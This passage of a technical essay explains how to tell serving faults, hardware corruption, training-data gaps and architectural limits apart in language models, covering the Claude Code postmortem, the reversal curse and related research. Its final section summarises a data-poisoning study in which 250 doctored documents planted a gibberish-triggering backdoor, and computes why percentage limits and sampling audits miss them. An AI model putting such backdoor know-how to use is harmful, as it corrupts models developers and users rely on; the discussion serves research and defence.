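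A fault that affects few requests is much harder to detect. Suppose a misrouted request has a 70% chance of a correct answer instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.92%, and detecting that drop would take nearly 4 million trials for each system. Even if every misrouted request failed, it would take about 62,000. But an engineer who suspects the long-context servers and tests them directly again needs only 290. Splitting results by server can therefore do more to reveal the fault than any practical increase in the size of the evaluation.

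The trials also have to be independent. Asking the same 500 questions six times doesn't count as 3,000 trials, because a model that fails a question once will often fail it again. Investigators can use fewer questions if they give both systems the same ones and look only at those where the results differ. If 5% of the questions go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by three points, but about 600 questions are enough.

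### Faults in the product around the model

Complaints about Claude Code started again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces them to three product changes and states that the API and serving layer were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses for thought made the program look frozen. Users found the model less intelligent, but most left the new default in place, and Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final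 responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Coding quality fell, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

To users, the 2026 episode looked much like the one in 2025, because each change affected different people at different times and together they seemed like a general decline. A customer could have told the two episodes apart by sending the same task straight to the API with high effort and their own prompt. The 2026 problem would have disappeared, although the model and the servers were the same, while the 2025 fault could still have occurred.

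The deletion bug and the prompt line were faults in the system design, so the failures they caused were architectural in that sense. The effort setting is harder to classify. The software did what Anthropic intended, and in the company's tests the setting lowered intelligence only slightly while making waits much shorter. Anthropic now calls it the wrong tradeoff, but whether a deliberate tradeoff counts as a fault depends on what users had reason to expect.

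The deletion bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments masked it when engineers tried to reproduce it. The prompt line had shown no problems in weeks of testing. Engineers found the problem by removing lines of the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials, which matters for a drop of that size. The number of comparisons matters too, since at a 5% false-alarm rate about one harmless line in twenty will appear harmful on any given evaluation. The drop is more convincing because it appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

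According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before changing code to editing first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. She was right that the decline was real, and the symptoms she reported fit the causes that Anthropic later named. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her report, but InfoQ doesn't identify any claim that the postmortem refutes. Even with more files, her method couldn't have shown which cause was responsible, because session files record behaviour, and a lower effort setting, deleted reasoning and altered weights can all make a model think less.

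InfoQ also describes a user who believed the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits and reported better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script changed five things at once.

### Other providers and gateways

Customers can compare companies that serve the same model if its weights are downloadable. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

 

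*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes similar gaps between providers and suggests likely reasons. A provider may use a different template, the fixed markup that marks where each message begins and ends. It may also *quantize* the model, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Quantizing changes the weights slightly, so an investigator should check for it before blaming the provider's hardware.

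Many applications also reach their models through a *gateway*, a service that passes requests on to several companies. The relay that one user suspected when gambling slogans appeared in April 2026 did a similar job. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) classify gateway faults by the layer where they arise and by whether they are loud or silent. A loud fault triggers ordinary monitoring, for instance with an error code, while a silent fault delivers the wrong content in a response marked as successful.

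| Layer | Loud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Network | a health check that blocks all other requests | |
| Streaming of replies | | separate tool calls merged into one |
| Conversation history | | simultaneous conversations overwriting each other |
| Model behaviour | | |
| Limits and costs | a request counter that never goes back down; programs that all retry at the same moment | |

The overwritten conversations occurred in Pandey and Singh's own test software. The system preserved context almost perfectly with 5 conversations running at once, but its score fell to about 28% with 100, because the model was receiving fragments of other people's conversations. The system still reported every request as successful. To a user, the model would have seemed forgetful, as in the Claude Code case. But here the failure rate rose with the load, which is hard to explain by a flaw in the weights.

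Pandey and Singh conclude that silent faults are the most severe. That is plausible, but their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent. The row for faulty model behaviour in their grid is empty because they found no case that met their standard of evidence. They treat this as a finding, but it results partly from their rules, which admit only failures with a fully understood mechanism. The grid also has no row for hardware or compilers, so Anthropic's compiler bug would probably be classed as faulty model behaviour, although there was nothing wrong with the model.

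### Why healthy machines disagree

Identical requests can get different answers even when every machine is working properly. This happens even at *temperature zero*, a setting at which the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits:

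$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \to 100 + 0.4 \to 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \to 100 + 0.8 \to 101$$

Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are tiny. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these differences can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are nearly equal. The rest of the answer may then differ too, since each token depends on the ones before it.

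*The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises an explanation from He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why the order of addition changes from one request to the next. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, known as *kernels*, vary the order of addition to suit the size of the batch. A kernel can give exactly the same result every time for the same batch, but users can't control which other requests are in the batch with theirs. Attackers can also exploit this.

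*Batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are probably slower, since kernels vary the order to run faster. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates candidate tokens with the fast kernels and then verifies them. Servers also often store their calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them, which can change the order of addition even for a request that runs alone.

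If the order of addition and the random seed are fixed, two runs on the same type of chip with the same software should match exactly, so a single mismatch is evidence of a fault. Otherwise, a mismatch is weak evidence, and an investigator has to compare failure rates over many trials. Batch-invariant code doesn't make the answers better, and a model that was wrong some of the time may become wrong every time.

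Customers of closed models get less help. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs. It offers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. When *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* tested OpenAI's API with fixed seeds over thousands of completions, the differences were sparse and clustered at a few token positions.

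Ordinary rounding is therefore a poor explanation for a gambling slogan in a programming answer. It can swap two tokens with almost equal probabilities, but something else must have made the slogan nearly as probable as the top token. In the missing-token bug at Anthropic, by contrast, the software compared numbers of unequal precision and discarded the most probable token.

### When the hardware is at fault

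Some chips produce wrong results without raising an error, which is called *silent data corruption*. It can come from manufacturing defects, ageing, radiation or, occasionally, sabotage. Most large computers have error-correcting memory, but this can't catch mistakes made during a calculation (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*).

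The best counts of silent data corruption come from training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed 6 of those stops to silent data corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, where 37 of 678 interruptions came from silent corruption or from calculations that produced invalid numbers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, though some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

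These counts include only corruption that somebody noticed, so the true figures are probably higher. To find bad machines, Salpekar and colleagues made training fully deterministic, ran the same steps on many machines and looked for any that produced different weights.

Much less is known about corruption while a model is serving users. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the parameters of open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then gave them mathematics and programming problems. Some outputs mixed English and Chinese, so hardware faults are a possible cause of foreign words. Others stopped early, contained fluent but faulty reasoning, or turned into garbled tokens. Faulty reasoning was the most common result at low error rates, and garbled tokens were the most common at high rates.

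The lowest rate in the experiment was one flipped bit in a trillion, which the paper gives as typical of error-corrected memory in data centres. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so about nine runs in ten at that rate would contain no flipped bits. Some of the faulty reasoning at that rate is probably the models' ordinary mistakes. Mixed languages appeared only at higher rates. The experiment shows that flipped bits can put Chinese words into an English answer, but it gives little reason to expect this on well-protected servers.

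Rerunning a failed request on the same machine and then on others helps to identify the cause. A passing disturbance will probably not recur anywhere. A defective chip should cause failures only on its own machine, while a software bug should affect every machine that runs the same build. But one clean rerun doesn't rule out a defective chip, because such chips often work correctly for long periods.

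For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. In one experiment, three of the 15 made no errors. Another machine ran correctly for 450 training steps before its results began to drift. Frequent checking left the chips less busy, which seems to have made errors rarer. Measuring could therefore hide the fault, as it did with Anthropic's compiler bug.

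The usual measure of training progress was little help in detecting the faults, because it stayed nearly identical on healthy and faulty machines while the weights drifted apart. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on the faulty machines, the results were usually about as accurate as those from a healthy one. But on one reading-comprehension task, a burst of errors near the end of training left a model with 0% accuracy, compared with 90.79% for the model trained on a healthy machine.

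Researchers disagree about which errors do lasting harm. A training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass had little lasting effect. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a lasting effect from forward-pass errors in the part of attention that decides which earlier tokens matter. Those errors barely disturbed training at first but left the largest deviation at the end. The two teams injected errors in different ways, and both used small models and error rates far above those of real hardware, so either result may not carry over to a large training run.

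If faulty hardware corrupts a model during training, the corruption ends up in the weights, and the resulting failure occurs on every server that runs the model. A rerun on a trusted stack will therefore rule out a serving fault and make the data or the architecture look like the cause. Developers who suspect the training hardware can restore a copy of the model saved before the suspected corruption and repeat the training from there, with the same data on tested machines. If the failure disappears, the data and the architecture were probably not the cause.

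## Telling a limit of the architecture from a gap in the training data

If a failure comes back after developers have retrained the model on tested machines, the cause is probably the training data, the training objective or the model architecture. To tell a data problem from an architecture problem, developers need two experiments, one that repairs only the data and one that changes only the architecture. The table gives the most natural interpretation of each pair of results.

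| | A new architecture helps | A new architecture doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Better data helps | data and architecture don't suit each other | a gap in the data |
| Better data doesn't help | a limit of the architecture | the objective, the training code, or repairs that were too small |

These readings are not proof, because extra data can compensate for a weak architecture without fixing it.

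The training objective needs a separate experiment because it often changes along with the architecture. GPT models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. GPT and BERT therefore differ in both objective and attention, so comparing their results can't show which of these differences is responsible.

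All of these experiments are easier to interpret with invented data. When a model fails to recall a real fact, an outsider can't tell whether the fact was missing from the training text, appeared there once, or appeared ten thousand times in another form. With invented people, the experimenter knows exactly what the model was trained on. The drawback is that a few thousand made-up sentences are very unlike web text.

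### The reversal curse in 2023

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on such a sentence could not answer the reversed question. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as a film director called Daphne Barrington. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) explains that pairing names and descriptions at random kept these facts from contradicting anything the models had already read.

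Berglund and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts in each order, with 30 wordings of each fact. The table gives the accuracy of the largest version, which had 175 billion parameters.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

On the reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. The result was the same for smaller models, a Llama model, different training settings and a much larger dataset. It was also the same when the experimenters added a third group of facts, stated in both orders, so that the model could learn the pattern.

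They also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order occurred in the training text. OpenAI may also have trained the model not to discuss private individuals.

The models did not fail this way when the fact was in the prompt, so the network could carry out the inference. The failure therefore came from how training stored the fact.

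### Repairing the data

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept the architecture and the next-token objective but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. In their simplest test, the training data stated every pair of invented names in the forward order, but only half the pairs in the backward order. They then tested the backward order of the other half. With ordinary training, accuracy was 0%. With text reversed word by word, it was 95.8% for two-word names and 2.0% for five-word names, because this also reversed the words within each name. When the reversal left names intact, accuracy was 100% at every name length.

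The repair worked only partly, however. On biographies of 100,000 invented people, it raised accuracy at naming the person from 0% to 99.0% when the question gave all six details, but left it at 0.0% when the question gave only the birth date. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the name to all six details together, since the name comes after them in a reversed biography. On real celebrities, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained this way found the child of a given parent within ten tries 10.4% of the time, against 3.9% for a standard model trained with the same computing power.

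They also argue that a larger sample of the web would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and a fact stated only once is stated in only one order.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to repair the training data without adding reversed facts. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 made-up couples. When the data included only each woman's husband, the model almost never named a man's wife. Accuracy rose to about 50% when they added statements that would be true of any couple, such as that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. It was nearly 100% for one-token names and 10% for three-token names.

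Ma and colleagues point out that the added sentences contain no new information about who married whom. But the sentences train the model to answer a question about a wife with the name "Alice", so the experiment is probably closer to training on reversed data than it looks. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" has the same logical content and didn't work.

### Changing the objective

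By late 2023, Lv, Zhang and colleagues, in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), had partly blamed the objective. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, make the argument precise. The probability of a text with two tokens can be written in two ways:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

Next-token training improves the model's estimates of the probability of the earlier token and the probability of the later token given the earlier one. If those estimates were perfect, the laws of probability would determine the probability of the later token and the probability of the earlier token given the later one, but nothing in training makes the network calculate them. Answering a question in reverse order requires the last of these, the probability of the earlier token given the later one.

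Kitouni and colleagues compared training objectives on invented key-value pairs. They trained the models on all the pairs and some of the questions, then tested them on other questions.

| Training objective | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with token-by-token reversed text added | 100% | 0% |
| Fill in blanks, always the same share of the text | 21% | 22% |
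| Fill in blanks, a random share of the text | 100% | 100% |

When a random share of the text is blanked out, a model learning to fill in the blanks eventually practices predicting any part of a text from any other part. If the share is fixed, a name may be longer than the blanked-out stretch, so the model never has to produce all of it. The experimenters first gave each training objective an architecture designed for it, so the architecture could have explained the results. But they also ran every objective on a single architecture and found consistent results.

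On 10,000 invented biographies, a model trained with the random-blank objective recovered a person's name from the birth date 68% of the time. Training on reversed text had failed completely on this kind of question.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, identified which part of this practice matters. They used Gemma-3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, and kept the next-token loss, but placed a copy of each fact with blanks before the fact itself in the training text. Reversal accuracy rose from near zero to 45.0% on fictional celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense words. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the improved version started from a model tuned to follow instructions and the baseline did not. When the blanks never fell on the first-named thing, accuracy was 0% on every dataset where they could run this test.

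They class this method as a change of objective, but it could equally count as a change of data, because the loss formula stays the same and only the text changes. The boundary between the two depends partly on how one describes the method.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at the model's internal states and found little sign that it stores a fact and its reverse together. A simple linear test couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The repaired models seem to have stored a second entry for the reverse question, although the test doesn't rule out a more complicated link between the two.

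### Changing the architecture

Changing the network alone has mostly failed to fix the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on invented people with two-token names. Accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0% regardless of the number of layers. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, found that the curse also persisted with much shorter internal vectors.

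But when Wang and Sun gave each person a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens, standard transformers did learn to reverse facts. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that is 1 when the right answer is always ranked first and 0.5 when it is always ranked second. Wang and Sun count the architecture as unchanged. But their method amounts to giving each person one token, which is an architectural change if the tokenizer is part of the architecture. Their result also fits that of Ma and colleagues, who got their best scores with one-token names.

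Wang and Sun suggest that a transformer represents a person differently when reading the name and when predicting it, so what it learns in one role doesn't carry over to the other. They built a model that predicts its own internal representation of the next person instead of the name. This model could reverse facts with ordinary two-token names, but it differs from a standard transformer in its training objective as well as its network. Adding a memory layer improved the model further but didn't help a standard transformer. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their design requires knowing in advance where each person appears in the text.

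Masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order, suffer less from the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the usual explanation, the models' training objective, only partly explains this. Training on "A is B" includes filling the blank in "\_\_ is B", but the reversed question has its blank at the other end, "B is \_\_", which that training doesn't cover.

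Their explanation uses a model with one layer. When the blank is at position *i* and B is at position *j*, B adds this amount to the score of A:

$$\alpha_{i,j} \, Y_{A,B}$$

*Y* measures how strongly B suggests A, and α is the attention from the blank to B. With a *relative* position encoding, which represents only the distance between tokens, *Y* is the same wherever B is, so training on one order raises the same *Y* that the other order uses. With an *absolute* encoding, which attaches a position to each token's vector, the evidence from B depends on where B is.

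Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing only the position encoding. They trained models on sequences of ten tokens in which the answer always came before the clue, then tested them on the opposite order.

| One-layer model | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion, absolute encoding | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Diffusion, relative encoding (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
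| Diffusion, relative encoding (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The last three rows properly test the effect of architecture, since the data and objective stay the same, and the architecture clearly matters. The test uses only pairs of symbols in a different order, though, not relations between people. A real model must also avoid reversing a relation when the reverse doesn't follow. "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice, and in experiments by Kitouni and colleagues, one kind of reversed training text led to that sort of mistake 44% of the time.

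### The verdict on the reversal curse

The experiments show that transformers can learn to reverse facts, because unmodified ones did so after a change in the training data. But a mere gap in the data is also an unsatisfying diagnosis, because few people would call a text defective for stating a fact once, and in several of these tests the training data contained thousands of other facts in both orders.

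The best-supported explanation combines next-token prediction with text that states most facts in one order. Most successful repairs train the model to produce the earlier name from the later material. The tokenizer and the position encoding affect how far that training carries over. Ma and colleagues and Golovneva and colleagues reduced the curse while keeping next-token prediction, so Kitouni and colleagues' description of the curse as an inherent failure of that objective seems too strong.

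The single-vector models come closest to showing an architectural failure, because their data and objective were ordinary. But giving each person a tokenizer entry fails the requirement that the altered system still does its job, because no tokenizer can have an entry for everyone a text might mention.

### The middle of long inputs

Language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a question and twenty documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was about 76% when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. With no documents, the model scored 56%.

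There is a good reason to suspect the architecture. In most language models, a *causal mask* lets each position use only itself and earlier positions. Suppose an untrained model has three tokens and each position pays equal attention to every token it can see. After one layer, the last position holds a third of each token. In the second layer it averages the three positions again, but the first position contains only token 1, and the second contains half of token 1 and half of token 2. The shares of the three tokens at the last position are now

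$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{11}{18}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) = \tfrac{5}{18}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac{2}{18}$$

Adding layers increases the advantage of early tokens. Real networks also pass each token's own vector forward unchanged, which weakens the effect. Many position encodings favour nearby tokens, which, combined with the advantage of early tokens, leaves those in the middle worst off. In their literature survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) likewise attribute part of models' sensitivity to order to the causal mask, independently of the training data.

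There is also evidence that gaps in the training data contribute to models missing information in the middle of long texts. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an existing model on long texts with questions whose answers could be anywhere, including the middle. The model's accuracy became much more even across positions, with no change to its architecture. Ordinary text may rarely reward a model for finding one sentence in the middle of a long document.

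The architecture seems to bias a model toward neglecting the middle of the context, but training can apparently largely correct this. The neglect is therefore not a hard limit, though a developer who changes the data without changing the mask or the position encoding has to train against that bias.

### Glitch tokens

*Glitch token* is the popular name for an under-trained entry in a model's vocabulary. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When people asked ChatGPT to repeat this string in early 2023, it replied with the word "distribute".

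Training adjusts a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the text. If it never occurs, the vector keeps roughly its random starting value, and a user who types the token feeds the network something close to noise. Each training step also lowers the scores of tokens that didn't come next, which pushes the output vectors of all unused tokens in much the same direction. *Fishing for Magikarp* uses the similarity between these output vectors to find tokens that may be untrained, then checks them by asking the model to repeat them.

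Both decisive experiments should work here. Developers can keep the tokenizer and add enough text containing the token, or keep the text and build a new tokenizer from it, which should leave out a string that hardly occurs. The fault is the mismatch between the tokenizer and the training text, though each may be sound on its own. The top left cell of the table at the start of this section describes this case. A new tokenizer is probably the more general repair because it removes many such tokens at once, but it requires retraining the model from scratch.

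### False answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason why language models confidently state falsehoods. Its main example is birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a general rule, so a model that hasn't read it can only guess.

Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If you remove one random mention of a birthday from the training text, the remaining text lacks that birthday only if this was its sole mention. The share of birthday mentions that are sole mentions is therefore a good estimate of how often the model will meet a birthday it has never read. If that share is 20%, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of such facts wrong after its first stage of training.

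This result holds for any architecture because no network can infer a birthday that is missing from its training text, though more training text can supply it. The result assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model imitates its training text by giving an answer, since a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, and here Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of tests. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing then never costs anything. They propose to deduct points for mistakes and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and the model's chance of being right is *q*, the expected score from guessing is

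$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a guess pays only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. That is a change to how developers reward and compare models, so the fault it addresses lies in the objective.

Some false answers do come from the architecture, and the same paper gives an example. A *trigram* model chooses each word based only on the two before it. Suppose half of its sentences begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and should continue "her mind", while the other half begin with "He" and should continue "his mind". When the model has to choose between "her" and "his", its only input is "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time. No amount of training text will help, but a network that can use the first word can get every sentence right.

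### What an impossibility theorem proves

The trigram argument is a small impossibility theorem. Such a proof can cover every possible setting of the weights, and so every dataset and objective that might produce them, whereas an experimenter can try only some datasets.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a theorem about *function composition*, which means applying one function to the result of another. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each person and the birthplace of each mother, then asks where Alice's mother was born. In symbols, the prompt describes functions *g* and *f*, each defined on *n* items and taking any of *n* values, and asks for *f*(*g*(*x*)). Consider a transformer with one layer, *H* attention heads, vectors of length *d* and numbers of *p* bits. If

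$$H(d+1)\,p < n \log_2 n$$

then there are functions for which the transformer gives a wrong answer, whatever its weights.

The proof works by counting bits. In a single layer, the final position collects information from the statements about *f* before *g*(*x*) is available there. Each head reduces those statements to a weighted sum, which takes *d* numbers, and a total weight, which takes one more. So the information about *f* that reaches the final position fits into *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. But *g*(*x*) could be any of the *n* items, so this summary would have to contain the value of *f* for all of them. There are *nⁿ* possible functions, and telling them apart takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. If the summary is smaller than that, two different functions must share a summary, and the transformer will be wrong about at least one of them.

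With 32 heads, vectors of length 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is about 2.1 million bits. The theorem then guarantees errors only when *n* is above roughly 124,000, so it doesn't explain a failure with ten people in the prompt.

The restriction to one layer matters even more. With two layers, the first can find Alice's mother and the second can look up the mother's birthplace. Writing out an intermediate step has the same effect, because once the model has written the mother's name, only a simple lookup remains. The theorem also concerns functions described in the prompt, so it doesn't directly explain why a model fails to combine two facts it learned in training.

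Other theorems cover deeper networks. Merrill and Sabharwal have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that a certain kind of shallow circuit can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that this excludes tasks with long chains of dependent steps. But many current models write intermediate steps before answering, and Merrill and Sabharwal have also shown that the restriction largely disappears when a model can write enough of them.

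Before attributing a real failure to such a limit, an investigator should therefore check that the model answered without intermediate steps, that the input was large enough for the theorem to apply, and that the model succeeds on shorter inputs of the same kind. If the failure disappears when the model writes out its reasoning, it came from a limit of answering in one pass.

Some theorems that look similar are about learning instead. Zhu and colleagues proved that training a simplified one-layer transformer on facts in one order leaves the reversed answer no more probable than a guess. Their theorem shows that this training doesn't find weights that give the right answer, not that no such weights exist. Ma and colleagues proved a similar result, then proved that the same simplified network does learn the reverse once the training data include their extra sentences. Their proofs assume equal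 attention to every token and treat "wife" as the exact mathematical opposite of "husband". A learning theorem is about a combination of architecture, data and objective, so it can't by itself show that the architecture is at fault.

### Failures "intrinsic to LLM architectures"

Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures into three types. They describe the first type, fundamental failures, as "usually intrinsic to LLM architectures" and say these failures appear across many tasks. The other two types are limitations in particular fields and answers that change when somebody rewords the question.

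This definition combines how widespread a failure is with where its cause lies, but the first is weak evidence for the second. Most popular language models share an architecture, next-token prediction and much of their training text, so a failure common to all of them could come from any of the three. The table lists several failures that Song and colleagues treat as fundamental, along with the evidence for an architectural cause.

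| Failure | Causes given by Song and colleagues | Evidence for a limit of the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal curse | mainly one-way training objectives | weak: new data or objectives reduce it in the same architecture |
| Combining facts | lack of planning; faulty steps in attention | a proof for one layer and large inputs; written steps help |
| Counting | tokenizer, position encoding, mix of training data | plausible, but the causes are not separated |
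| Sensitivity to order | training text, causal mask, human feedback | good for a bias, weak for a hard limit |

The reversal curse fits their definition worst. They attribute it to the training objective, and the fixes they list are changes to the training data. They also cite a finding that BERT, which is also a transformer, doesn't have the problem.

Counting is a better candidate for an architectural limit. A model that receives "strawberry" as one or two tokens doesn't directly see its letters, and a tokenizer that cut text into single letters would remove that obstacle. Song and colleagues conclude that the limitations "largely arise from current LLM architectures" and recommend new designs. But they also list the mix of training data as a cause, and fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning as partial remedies. To settle the question, somebody would have to train two models on the same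 text with different tokenizers, then give one of them many more examples of counting.

Song and colleagues qualify their claim with "usually", and elsewhere they name training methods alongside architecture. Their category is useful as a list of failures to expect in almost any current language model. It is less reliable as a guide to repairs, because a developer who took "intrinsic" literally might redesign the network to fix the reversal curse when changing the training text would have helped.

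## Telling poisoned data from poor data

When experiments show that a failure came from the training data, developers may still need to know whether somebody tampered with it. They can't determine this from the trained model, because training adjusts the weights to predict the text better regardless of why someone wrote it. The same documents in the same order produce the same weights whether they got into the training data by accident or by design.

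A casino's marketers may fill a website with slogans to attract customers, and a saboteur may copy the site to make language models repeat the slogans. Only the saboteur is poisoning the data, because the marketers weren't trying to change a model. But a model would learn the same thing from either site, so evidence of intent has to come from the documents' history and the people behind them.

### How few documents are enough

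The German-switching Pythia model came from a study that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. In the main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents at random through the text to teach the models to output gibberish after a particular phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra versions of the two smallest sizes with larger or smaller amounts of clean text.

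The attack failed at every size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250. The doctored documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training text for the smallest and largest models, that is

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The share fell by a factor of more than twenty without weakening the attack, which undermines any check based on percentages. The last column shows how many suspicious documents of average length would pass a check that allows up to 0.001% of a dataset to be suspicious text.

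| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents within a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,547 |

The limit would just about protect the two smaller models, but for the largest it would let through six times as many documents as the attack needs. Reading a random sample wouldn't help much either. If every document had this average length, an auditor would need to read about 20,000 of them to have an even chance of finding a poisoned one in the smallest dataset, and about 430,000 in the largest.

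It isn't clear why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. One plausible reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger phrase, so it does little to undo what the model has learned about the phrase. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned data.

"Near-constant" is a fairly loose description, since the experiment shows only that the threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents at each size, so it could differ by a factor of two between models. The behaviour was also very simple, and the models had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In its summary of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

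### Experiments in 2026

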